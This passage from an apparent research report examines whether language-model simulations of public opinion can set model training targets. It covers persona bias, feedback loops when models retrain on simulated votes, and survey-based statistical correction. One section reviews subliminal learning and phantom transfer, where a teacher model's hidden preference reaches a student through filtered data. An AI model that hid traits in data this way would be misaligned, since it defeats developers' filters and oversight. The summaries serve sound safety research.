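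That ratio is probably too high. One of the five statements, that the other side has good reasons for its views, is favourable, but the published averages don't reverse its score. Real participants' agreement with it rose by about one point, which the average counts as extra hostility. Reversing the score makes the human change −0.62 and Gemini's −1.31, so Gemini's change was about twice the human one. The paper doesn't give the scores needed to correct Claude's and Llama's figures. GPT-5.1 still moved in the wrong direction after the correction, by 0.53.

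The researchers also replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess. After reading these, the GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas each became 0.75 points less hostile on the original scoring, a larger change than real people showed after a weekend of political discussion. As with the sealed monologues, the personas changed without hearing any relevant argument. The political briefing did affect GPT-5.1's personas, which became more hostile after reading it.

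Policy questions matter more for a simulated assembly. Real participants changed their answers by at least a point 67% of the time, compared with 24% for Llama-3.3-70B, the simulator in the 2025 assembly. Some of the human changes must be noise, because people often answer the same question differently when asked twice, but the gap is large. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of the 47 policy questions.

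In a side experiment, Wali and Tayyab added other personas' remarks to the prompt. On the questions about the other party, this reduced GPT-5.1's change from +0.50 to +0.17, closer to the human result. But it increased Gemini's overshoot from 6.5 to 18 times the human change on the original scoring.

### Voting for people's long-term interests

Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as constituents would, and a trustee, who votes for what seems best for them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave four language models both roles. A trustee's vote, like the result of a simulated deliberation, replaces what people say now with a model's idea of a better-considered view, though nobody deliberates in this study.

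Fulay and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 100 profiles of American voters. They then tested language models as delegates and as trustees, and also recorded each model's default vote. As a delegate, a model predicted how a voter would vote on a proposal. As a trustee, it scored how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that voter in the short and long term, and a formula chose the option with the higher weighted total.

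On contested issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, giving more weight to the long term raised the votes' agreement with the default from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Much of the change came from Republican profiles, whose agreement rose from 19% as delegates to 62% as trustees. Agreement among Democratic profiles fell from 92% to 86%. On these issues, the models mostly judged that Republicans' long-term interests would be served by policies the same models expected Republicans to reject.

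The researchers also tested five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. The trustee votes generally moved closer to the experts' views. Support for restricting emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, partly because its votes on tariffs depended on the wording.

Every model's default view already matched the experts' view on all five topics, so a move towards the experts was also a move towards the default. The results therefore can't show whether the models worked out what would benefit the voter or returned to their default. Distinguishing the two would require a topic on which a model's default contradicts the experts.

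### Why idealised opinions are harder to check

A developer can check a prediction of what farmers say about a carbon tax by asking some farmers, but it's much harder to check a prediction of what they would say after reflection. The model has to predict which facts they would learn, how much each fact would matter to them, and how they would weigh a higher fuel bill now against less flooding in 2050. A census profile contains almost nothing about this, so these predictions rest on the model's own assumptions.

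Some of those assumptions may be improvements. If farmers wrongly believe that the tax comes with no rebate, a better-informed vote should correct for that mistake. But no fact settles how much someone ought to sacrifice for people living in 2050, and the model has to assume an answer to that too.

In the invented carbon tax case, 50% of the public support the tax and the model's default is 80%. Suppose a simulated deliberation produces 70%. If a real assembly would also have reached 70%, the simulation is right and pass-through is zero. If the real assembly would have stayed at 50%, pass-through is

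$$\frac{70-50}{80-50}=0.67$$

An ordinary survey can't distinguish these cases, because it measures opinion before deliberation. A defender of the simulation can always say that informed people would end up at the model's default, and only a real deliberation can show otherwise. Even the Shin-Kori comparison isn't enough to calculate a pass-through figure, because Jang and colleagues don't report how the models would vote on the reactors without a persona.

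### The case for simulating deliberation anyway

Rountree and Gastil (2026) propose something more modest than a simulated assembly in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Journal of Deliberative Democracy). They want simulations to help people deliberate, and they reject using them to decide policy. In their demonstration, GPT-4o played a parent, a school counsellor, a student and others discussing mental health in schools, and the characters raised issues of fairness, access and privacy.

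Rountree and Gastil suggest that trainee facilitators could practise by interrupting a simulated discussion and seeing how it develops. In an emergency, a health official could generate a discussion within minutes, edit a summary of it and send it to affected communities for comment within three days. They leave testing outside the scope of their essay, but say it should check, among other things, whether the characters represent the range of views and whether groups shift as real groups do. Jang and colleagues' results are discouraging on both points.

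Listing arguments is the most defensible use, because the personas only have to produce relevant reasons, not hold them in the right proportions. GPT-6-sol's personas nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over a debate, and about three-quarters of the personas gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues think this use is promising, though they had no data on whether real Koreans make the same arguments. Facilitator training is more doubtful, since trainees would practise on participants who discount each other's arguments and change sides when left alone. The emergency consultation at least ends with real people commenting, although the summary may influence what they comment on.

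Rountree and Gastil also suggest that local governments short of money could use simulations in place of advisory panels. This is hard to reconcile with their insistence that simulations should complement human deliberation. No member of the public would be there to correct the result. A simulated assembly that set a model's training targets would have the same weakness, and its result would affect everyone who uses the model.

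## Does retraining copy, shrink or enlarge the simulator's bias?

Retraining can copy, shrink or enlarge the simulator's bias. One round of training on simulated votes mostly copies the errors in those votes. If the retrained model then simulates the citizens in the next round, the bias can fade, settle at a steady level or grow. This depends on how much of the bias carries over each round, what new errors the simulation adds and how much human data the developer mixes in. No published study appears to have run a chain of simulated assemblies, so the evidence on repeated rounds comes from models trained on generated biographies, tweets and image labels.

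### What one round copies

The simulator's default first influences the votes it casts in role-play, and training on those votes then gives the retrained model a new default. Pass-through measures only the first step. In the 2025 assembly, the second step worked fairly well, since the small model agreed with the simulated majority on 90.6% of new pairings, though it would also have learned any mistakes in the votes.

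Some errors do get smaller. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) examines the general case, in which a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's predictions. These predictions can be better to train on than the raw data because the teacher has smoothed out some of the noise. But the student can inherit the teacher's persistent errors no matter how much data it gets. Training on simulated votes would likewise average out much of the sampling noise, but in the carbon tax example it would keep the 12 points by which the simulated public overstates support.

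Corrections may not carry over as well as errors. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods for stopping models from relying on spurious correlations, shortcuts that happen to work in the training data. Student models that learned from a corrected teacher often relied on these shortcuts more than the teacher did. The corrections carried over best when the two models were similar in size, but in the 2025 assembly the simulator had 70 billion parameters and the retrained model had 8 billion.

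Training on a model's answers can also change things that the answers weren't about. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 and Mixtral models (the teachers) answer 52,000 everyday instructions, then trained other models (the students) on the answers. The students then agreed with their teachers more often about which of two texts was better, by up to 13.2%. But some of the students' scores on tests of social stereotypes fell even though their teachers' scores were higher. The larger Llama model became less biased on most parts of one test, but its score for bias about disability rose from 7.7% to 13.9%. So a developer can't predict the side effects of retraining from the simulator's own scores, and has to test the retrained model.

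### Mixing biased text into the training data

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "bias inheritance" for the way biases in generated text spread, and sometimes grow, when a model trains on that text. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Mazeika and colleagues retrained. It wrote professional biographies and answers to opinion questions, which the researchers mixed with human-written ones to make training data that was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% generated.

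In the gender experiments, researchers trained the model on 3,600 biographies of people in six professions, then tested whether it could identify people's professions from new biographies. Adding generated text made the model more accurate for men and less accurate for women, whatever the share of generated text or the type of bias it contained. The model also recommended higher salaries for both sexes than before, but the increase was larger for men in most conditions.

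The experiments on culture had more mixed results. Performance fell further as the share of generated data rose on tasks closely tied to prejudice, such as detecting misogyny, but a share of 10% or 20% generally improved performance on less closely related tasks. A developer who looked only at average performance might therefore conclude that the generated data had helped.

In most of these conditions, Li and colleagues prompted the model to write biased text, which a developer running an assembly wouldn't do. Their neutral condition, where the prompts gave no hint about gender, is the closest to an assembly. In that condition the model wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including software engineering. Yet it also produced the widest disparities between groups in hiring recommendations. How often a group appeared in the generated data was a poor guide to whether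 it would gain from that data, and the same could be true of an assembly whose members match the census.

The direction of the effect also depended on the model. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, replacing half of 89,600 human-written biographies with biased ones. Recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and the model recommended women for jobs more often. They suggest, without testing it, that alignment training had made GPT-4o-mini more sensitive to gender bias, so the new data pushed it further towards favouring women. All these experiments trained on text, while an assembly trains on vote shares, which may carry less of the simulator's other habits.

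### Can a leaning pass through unrelated answers?

Research on subliminal learning gives some reason to think that the simulator's politics could reach the retrained model even if a developer left contested political questions out of the simulated assembly and trained only on harmless ones.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal it often named the teacher's. The effect was reliable in several of OpenAI's models but appeared for only a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. If political leanings spread the same way, even a simulator's votes on kayaks and cloud storage could make a retrained model more left-wing.

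*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argued that the effect was a by-product of one training method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In the paper's experiments, transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at low and high ones, and absent when all the parameters were trained. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the standing instructions matched those used in training. With no standing instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

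Two later papers suggest that "artifact" is too strong a word. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each rank, and transfer no longer peaked at middling ranks but fell as the rank rose. A student trained on about 25,800 of a cat-loving teacher's number lists named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time at rank 1, and 3% of the time when the researchers trained all its parameters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M.

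Tang and colleagues also measured how much the teacher and student need to have in common. When both started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in size, only 18% of students passed the same test, and the typical rise among them was 2 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this difference to what the student learns, which is a fixed adjustment to its internal activity that imitates the effect of the teacher's instructions and works mainly in a model with the same starting point.

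The risk is therefore greatest when a developer retrains the simulator on its own votes. It was probably smaller in the 2025 experiment, because the simulator and the retrained model differed in size. But in that experiment, Mazeika and colleagues also penalised changes to the small model's internal activity to protect its other abilities. Feng and colleagues found that penalties for moving away from the original model made subliminal transfer stronger, but they tested penalties on parameters and output probabilities, so the effect of a penalty on internal activity is still unknown.

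An assembly's training data also has less room for hidden signals than long lists of numbers do, since each question adds only a vote share between two letters. The simulator plays many different people, so the effects of their individual prompts might largely cancel out, leaving mainly what the simulated citizens have in common, which could include the model's default. This is speculation, because the experiments gave each teacher one fixed trait and mostly concerned animals.

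A related effect, phantom transfer, is closer to politics. The teacher is instructed to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers ordinary requests. Researchers remove every answer that mentions the country or seems to favour it, but a student trained on the rest still picks up the preference. Feng and colleagues note that people and models can often find subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, so the filter may be too weak.

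They also found that a direct question can miss a trait. Many of their Qwen students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but put the teacher's animal into stories and other everyday answers. The 2025 assembly's main test used only questions with one-letter answers.

### A simple model of repeated rounds

Suppose the retrained model plays the citizens in the next assembly, and a model trained on that assembly's votes plays them in the one after. A recurrence, a rule that calculates each round from the one before, illustrates how the bias could develop. It doesn't come from measured data.

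Let $d_t$ be the gap in percentage points between the model's default and real opinion after $t$ rounds. Let $\beta$ be pass-through, and let $c$ be a fixed error that the simulation adds every time, perhaps because it always gets farmers wrong. Then

$$d_{t+1}=\beta d_t+c$$

In the carbon tax example, the default starts 30 points above the public's 50%.

| Pass-through | Fixed error | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
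|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 12 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 18 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 36 | 43.2 | 50 (the maximum) | 50 |

With a pass-through of 0.4 and no other error, the loop cleans itself up. The same pass-through with a fixed error of 6 points leaves the model permanently wrong. The gap stops changing when $d=\beta d+c$, which gives

$$d=\frac{c}{1-\beta}=\frac{6}{1-0.4}=10$$

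With a pass-through of 1.2, the gap grows by a fifth each round. The third round would bring it to 51.8 points, but support can't exceed 100%, so the gap stops at 50.

When pass-through is below 1, the starting point eventually stops mattering. A model that began 30 points below real opinion would move to 6 points below, then 3.6 above, then 7.4 above, and would also settle at 10 above. By then its original leaning has gone, and the remaining 10-point error comes from the way the simulation works. A critic who looked for the original leaning would miss that error.

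A low pass-through can be very misleading, as the Korean personas with life stories show. Their pass-through was only 0.13, yet on climate technology they gave 12% support where the model's default was 100% and the survey figure was 51%. If the simulation repeated that error, the recurrence would lower support to about 1% in the second round, taking the default past the survey figure to the opposite extreme.

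The recurrence assumes that training copies the votes perfectly, that pass-through and the fixed error stay the same in every round, and that real opinion doesn't change. The second assumption is probably the weakest, because retraining alters the model that plays the next set of citizens. A model trained to give the national split on every question might become worse at playing a farmer, or personas might shift its answers more easily because its default is less extreme. These changes would push pass-through in opposite directions.

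Nobody seems to have measured whether retraining on simulated assemblies copies, shrinks or enlarges the simulator's bias. Mazeika and colleagues stopped after one round. To measure it, researchers would have to record the model's default and the simulated vote in every round, on questions where they also know what the public thinks.

### How much human data keeps the loop stable

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) proved a limit on how far this kind of loop can drift when people keep contributing. In their example, some users of a photo-tagging system tag their own pictures, while others accept the tags a model suggests. The developer later trains a new model on all the pictures.

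In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the current model labels $k$. Let $\delta$ be the calibration error, the most by which training can shift the model's bias away from the bias in its training data. The theorem says that the model's bias never differs from the bias in the human labels by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The recurrence gives a quick way to see why. Suppose the developer trains only on the latest round of data. A fraction $k/(m+k)$ of it comes from the model, so only that fraction of the model's deviation $d$ gets into the training data. Training then adds at most $\delta$. In the worst case, the deviation stops growing when

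$$d=\frac{k}{m+k}\,d+\delta$$

and solving for $d$ gives the limit in the theorem. The model-made share of the data plays the part of pass-through, and the calibration error plays the part of the fixed error.

With a calibration error of 2 points and equal numbers of human and model-made labels, the model can drift by up to 4 points. If only one label in ten is human, it can drift by up to 20 points. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit. Keeping the original human data in the pool slows the worst-case drift but never stops it, because those data make up a shrinking share of the pool.

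The theorem requires that the mix of questions stay the same in every round and that the new human labels come from the same population as the old ones. The calibration error must also stay within its limit whatever the labels look like, and it mustn't grow with the dataset. For a simulated assembly, that error would have to include mistakes in the role-play as well as in the training. If simulated votes can be 12 points off, as in the carbon tax example, the drift is limited to 24 points when half the votes are human. When only one vote in ten is human, the limit is 120 points, which is too high to constrain drift on a 100-point scale.

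Taori and Hashimoto found that bias barely changed in one experiment and grew in another. In the first, they trained a classifier on images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds of retraining, the share of images it labelled "dog" had risen by 0.8 points when models made 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they made half. The second experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking. In a group of activities where about 70% of the people were labelled as women, the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, that figure had risen to 97% when models made 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when they made half.

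Activities that were mostly male in the photographs became more male over the same rounds. A feedback loop can therefore enlarge opposite biases at the same time. In a simulated assembly, this could make each group look more like its stereotype while the national total barely changed.

### Sampling or choosing the likeliest answer

The size of the calibration error depends heavily on how the model gives its answers. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses. Nothing in the pictures shows which, but two-thirds of the human labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label every one of them a nurse. This gives it the best chance of being right about each picture, but it raises the share of nurses in the next round's data from 67% towards 100%. A model that samples, assigning "nurse" to a random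 two-thirds of the pictures, makes more mistakes about individuals but keeps the share at 67%.

Mazeika and colleagues trained their model to match vote shares, which is the stable choice. Training on the majority's answer instead would turn 62% support for the carbon tax into a target of 100%.

But sampling doesn't guarantee the right proportions. Setting the temperature to 0.5, for example, squares the odds between two answers, so a model that gives a 62% probability to supporting the tax produces that answer 73% of the time. If the developer trains the next model to match that share and samples from it at the same setting, support rises to 88%, and in the third round to 98%. Alignment training often narrows the range of answers in a similar way, even at the normal temperature. Narrowing could also plausibly push pass-through above 1, since it makes each majority bigger than the one before.

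Taori and Hashimoto compared the two methods by training GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences from the web. Over 13 rounds, models wrote 80% of the new training text. One set of models sampled their words, while the other used beam search, which looks for the most likely complete passage. They counted the models' quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive writing. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per passage with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

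The beam search result exceeded the theorem's limit, which the researchers had calculated from an estimate of the first model's calibration error alone. Later models could have larger errors, so the result doesn't contradict the proof. It shows that a developer can't measure the error once and treat the calculated limit as a guarantee.

In the same experiment, toxicity drifted the other way. About 23% of the human-written text was toxic by the researchers' measure, compared with 14.5% of the first models' output. With sampling the figure was still 14.5% at the end, but with beam search it fell to 11.5%. Choosing the most likely answer exaggerated whatever the first models did differently from people, which here was being more polite. If a simulator makes its citizens too polite, retraining could similarly make the public's angrier opinions even rarer in its output.

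### What happened in real chains

Researchers first worried that training models on their own output would reduce quality. Shumailov and colleagues showed that successive models lose rare kinds of text and drift from the original data, a process known as model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) then found that mixing real data with the generated data can ease the problem. More recently, researchers have studied how such training affects bias.

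Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a very small Qwen model on human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had it complete biographies from their opening words, trained it on the results and repeated this for five rounds. Each time, they measured how much better the model recognised a profession for one sex than for the other. This gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. As with the photographs of activities, existing biases grew, and the model favoured women more strongly for nurses and men more strongly for professors.

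Proskurina and colleagues say that the bias grew before the usual signs of collapse appeared, and that the model got better at predicting text. The evidence for better prediction is weak, because they tested it on each round's own training data, and generated text is easier to predict. The bias did grow before other signs of collapse in the first round, when the gap rose to 15.8 and scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved. But over the next two rounds, the gap stayed about the same while the test score fell from 42% to 36%.

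In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round, then fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model's general knowledge score had fallen to 24.6%, about what it would get by guessing. The gap may therefore have narrowed because the model had stopped distinguishing between people, rather than because the loop was correcting itself.

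The researchers also started each round from the same earlier model, so that only the generated data carried over. They report that this weakened the effect, but it did so only with completed biographies, where the final gap was 17.9 instead of 19.4. With whole biographies, the final gap was larger, at 18.9 instead of 13.5. Restarting from the earlier model kept the model more capable, but the bias still passed through the data.

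Li, Chen and colleagues also ran several rounds, using the neutral condition and adding new human biographies each time so that half of the data was always real. The gap between the salaries recommended for men and women widened from round to round, and the accuracy of profession labels eventually fell for both sexes. Keeping half of the data human was evidently not enough to stop the bias from growing, which matches the results for the photographs of activities.

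Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a political chain in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, using tweets by US senators. They split the tweets into left-wing and right-wing sets and mixed them in five proportions, from all left to all right. For each mixture, they trained a small model and had it write new tweets, which went into a pool with more human ones. In each later generation, they trained a fresh model on a sample from the pool.

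Mixtures that started far to the left or far to the right became more moderate. A mixture that started moderately left moved further left, and one that started moderately right ended up on the left. Across generations, the share of neutral tweets rose and the share of extreme tweets fell, while the shares of mildly partisan tweets stayed about the same.

Kovač and colleagues treat these as three different regimes, in which a bias shrinks, grows or reverses. A simpler reading is that all the mixtures were converging on the same position, slightly left of centre. The recurrence would produce all three patterns if pass-through is below 1 and a small fixed error pushes to the left. It fits these results only loosely, because the lean here is measured from the political centre and not from public opinion. Still, the results suggest that a chain can grow less extreme while the model's politics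 replace those of its human authors.

The scale may be skewed, though. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model that played the citizens in the 2025 assembly, judged how left-wing or right-wing each tweet was. If it rates neutral tweets as slightly left-wing, a chain that drifts towards neutral tweets will appear to settle slightly to the left, even if it has no political drift. Ratings by people from both parties would help show whether the model's ratings are skewed.

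The models in this experiment had only one to two billion parameters, and they wrote tweets without role-playing anyone. Their only target was the text itself. An assembly gives its model explicit vote shares on chosen questions. These might keep the model closer to the intended answers, or they might entrench the simulator's errors more firmly.

The proportion of human data does matter in the chains, as in the theorem, though not in a simple way. In a separate test on general Twitter posts, Kovač and colleagues found almost no loss of quality or variety when one new post in 16 came from a model. The losses grew as that share rose, then levelled off once models wrote about half of the new posts. The pattern differed for other collections of text, and for Wikipedia the losses were largest at intermediate shares.

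They also trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together. The properties of the human text from one source rarely predicted what happened to the text generated for another. Of 21 statistically significant relationships, only three held across sources. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a trait spreads from number lists to everyday conversation. That finding concerns a specific preference, while this one concerns the quality and variety of text. Together they suggest two separate risks for a developer. Human answers on one subject may do little to protect another, and a bias in one subject might still spread.

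## How can real survey answers correct a simulated public?

If a developer has some real answers to a question, they can measure how far the simulated answers differ from them and subtract the difference from the simulated total. This removes the simulator's leaning on that question, along with any other error the simulated citizens share. The developer still needs almost as many interviews, though, because the simulation usually adds little to what the real answers already show.

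Anchor data are answers from real people that a developer uses to check or correct a simulation. The developer can use them to give the simulator a pass-or-fail test, to correct its results statistically, or to train it. Only the statistical correction comes with a mathematical guarantee about the corrected figure. Testing only measures the simulator's error, and training may reduce that error without showing how much remains.

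### Testing on held-out questions

In a simple test, the developer compares simulated and real answer shares on held-out questions. The simulator passes if its average error is below a limit the developer set beforehand.

The error limit has to allow for chance differences in who takes the survey. With 100 real answers to each evenly divided question, even a perfect simulation would miss the survey's figure by about 4 percentage points on average, so a limit of 3 points would reject it. With 500 answers per question, the average chance error falls to 1.8 points.

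When a model passes a test against real survey answers, how far that result applies to other questions depends on how the developer chose the test questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a sound method, in which the researcher lists every question of interest, draws some at random for people to answer, and uses the model's error on those to estimate its error on the whole list. Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions and tests a random 60. If the average error is 8 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average for the full list is probably between 6.5 and 9.5 points.

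Hullman and colleagues are more critical of studies that show a model matching people in one setting and then use it alone in another. In one large comparison they cite, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published studies. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. A simulator that finds an effect almost everywhere would easily pass a test of well-known effects.

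Predicting a particular person's views is harder than matching survey totals. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested individual predictions using a telephone survey of 1,206 people about Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three models each respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then asked for that person's answers to 14 others. Despite the paper's title, both sets of questions came from the same survey.

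The best model got 52% of answers right. Always guessing the most common answer would have got 47% right, and a random forest, a standard statistical method, got 58% after training on other respondents' answers to the same 14 questions. The models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, but only 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. That question's 11-point scale makes exact matches harder, but the random forest still got 56% of its answers right.

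The prompts also included figures on how the whole population had answered, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have estimated the totals themselves. It does raise doubt about census profiles, because a statistical model given only people's demographics did barely better than always guessing the most common answer (47.0% against 46.6%). Almost all of the useful information was in people's other opinions, which the census doesn't collect.

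### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to combine a few real measurements with many predictions. To estimate a vote share, the developer needs profiles of a large number, $N$, of people and has the simulator answer as each of them. A smaller random sample of $n$ people answer for themselves, and the simulator also answers as each of them.

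Let $f(x)$ be the simulated answer for someone with profile $x$, and let $y$ be a real person's answer, with 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)$$

where the $\tilde{x}_j$ are the profiles in the large group and the $x_i$ are those in the real sample. The first term is the simulated public's share in favour. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average gap between simulated and real answers.

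Suppose the simulator would give a share of $s$ if it answered for the whole population, and the real share is $h$. Over many samples, the first term averages $s$ and the second averages $s-h$, so the estimate averages

$$s-(s-h)=h$$

On average, none of the gap passes through to the corrected total, whether it comes from the simulator's default stance, a crude stereotype of how farmers vote, or a tendency to pick the first option.

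In the invented carbon tax case, suppose that 62% of 10,000 simulated citizens favour the tax. The developer also asks 500 real people, of whom 51% are in favour. When the simulator answers as those same 500 people, the share is 61%. The simulator therefore overstates their support by 10 points, and the corrected estimate is

$$62\%-(61\%-51\%)=52\%$$

The same sum can be written as $51\%+(62\%-61\%)$. The 51% comes from the survey, and the simulation adds only one percentage point, because its answers suggest that these 500 people are slightly less keen on the tax than the wider population. After the correction, the developer relies on the model only to estimate how the sample might differ from everyone else.

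Pollsters already adjust for such differences by weighting their samples to match the census. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long called their formula for an average the difference estimator. The formula would work equally well if the language model were replaced with a table of how each age group and region answered an earlier survey. A developer should compare the simulation with an ordinary weighted survey before crediting it with an improvement.

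In large samples, a 95% confidence interval from this method contains the real share at least 95% of the time, however bad the simulator is. This guarantee holds only if the 500 respondents are a random sample from the same population as the 10,000 profiles and the simulator wasn't trained on the respondents' answers. If it was, the gap would be smaller for those 500 than for everyone else, and the correction would be too small. The guarantee also covers only the question the respondents answered.

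Without a correction, the intervals can be nearly useless. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used GPT-3.5's simulations of respondents to the American National Election Studies to estimate 33 averages, which measured how warmly Democrats, Republicans and independents felt about 11 subjects in 2020. Intervals that treated the simulated ratings as real contained the true average in only 3% of cases. The paper's method uses the simulator's errors in the 2016 survey and needs no real answers from 2020, but it assumes that the errors in the two years are alike.

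### What the simulation adds to the survey

The corrected estimate has two sources of random error:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p})=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f-y)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}$$

Suppose the simulated and real answers agree for 80% of people. The gap $f-y$ is then 0 for those 80%. Since it averages 0.10, it must be +1 for 15% of people and −1 for the other 5%, which gives it a variance of $0.20-0.10^2=0.19$. The variance of the simulated answers is $0.62\times0.38=0.236$. Together these give

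$$\frac{0.19}{500}+\frac{0.236}{10{,}000}=0.000404$$

The survey alone has a variance of $0.51\times0.49/500=0.000500$. It would have needed about 620 people instead of 500 to be as precise as the corrected estimate. The correction reduces the 95% margin of error from 4.4 points to 3.9.

The bias is gone, but the 10,500 simulated answers replace only about 120 real ones. If a real answer costs a dollar and a simulated one costs a cent, the developer spends $105 on simulated answers to save about $120 on real ones.

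At 70% agreement, the variance of the gap rises to 0.29, and the 500 respondents give only as much precision as about 410 would without the simulation. The correction is still unbiased, but the simulated answers add more noise than they remove, so the developer would have done better to ignore them. With these numbers, the simulator has to match people about 75% of the time before it helps.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by giving the simulation an adjustable weight, $\lambda$:

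$$\hat{p}_\lambda=\bar{y}+\lambda\left(\bar{f}_N-\bar{f}_n\right)$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the real share in the sample, $\bar{f}_N$ is the simulated share in the large group and $\bar{f}_n$ is the simulated share in the sample. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives the survey alone. The two simulated shares estimate the same quantity, so their difference averages zero and the estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight. The developer can therefore choose the weight purely for precision. Minimising the variance gives

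$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)\,(1+n/N)}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how much simulated and real answers vary together across people. The next table shows how large an ordinary survey would have to be to match the precision that the 500 real respondents provide in the carbon tax case.

| Simulator matches the person | Worth at full weight | Best weight | Worth at best weight |
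|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 310 | 0.2 | 520 |
| 70% | 410 | 0.4 | 590 |
| 80% | 620 | 0.6 | 780 |
| 90% | 1,230 | 0.8 | 1,370 |

At the best weight, adding the simulation doesn't make the estimate less accurate than the survey alone. But the developer has to estimate that weight from the same 500 people, so in a small sample the simulation can still make the estimate slightly worse. If the simulator gives everyone the same answer, the two simulated shares are identical, and the corrected estimate is the survey's own figure, no better and no worse.

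The simulator can also predict each person's probability of being in favour instead of a yes-or-no vote. Suppose the public consists of two equal groups, with 70% of one and 30% of the other in favour, and the simulator has learned these rates exactly. If each simulated citizen votes with their group's majority and the simulator's answers get full weight, 500 real respondents give an estimate only as precise as 400 would without the simulator. If the simulator answers 0.7 or 0.3 instead, the estimate is as precise as one from about 590. This is another reason to ask a model to describe groups rather than play their members.

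### How large the savings have been

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) turned the method into a plan for whole studies, which they call the mixed-subjects design. Researchers use it to work out how many human participants would give the same precision as a combined sample, or which mix of people and simulations gives enough precision for a fixed budget. In a test on moral dilemmas, they added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones. Hullman and colleagues, who include Broska, report that the combination was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions.

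The gains were even smaller on a political question. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used four models to simulate answers to three American survey questions about what people had eaten the day before, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and whether Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of their decisions. The researchers tried four kinds of simulation, two of which involved extra training, and corrected each with 100 real answers.

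Without correction, the simulations missed the true average by 35% to 86% of its value, depending on the method. Correcting at full weight reduced the error to 7% to 19%, but made the 100 real answers equivalent to only 57 to 68. With a tuned weight, the error fell to 3% to 5%, and the 100 answers were equivalent to 101 to 107. These figures are averages over the three questions. The best result on a single question was 114, for the one about food.

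On the Supreme Court question, the average weight was 0.05, and adding the simulation made the 100 real answers as informative as at most 103. At that weight the method barely uses the simulation, so almost all of the bias removal came from the real answers. Most questions in a simulated assembly would be like this one rather than like questions about food.

Better models should increase the savings, but Hullman and colleagues doubt that they can grow without limit, because people's opinions are inconsistent and hard to predict. They also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's bias might do just as well with the human data alone. That is probably true for the three questions that Krsteski and colleagues studied.

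### When model output can count as data

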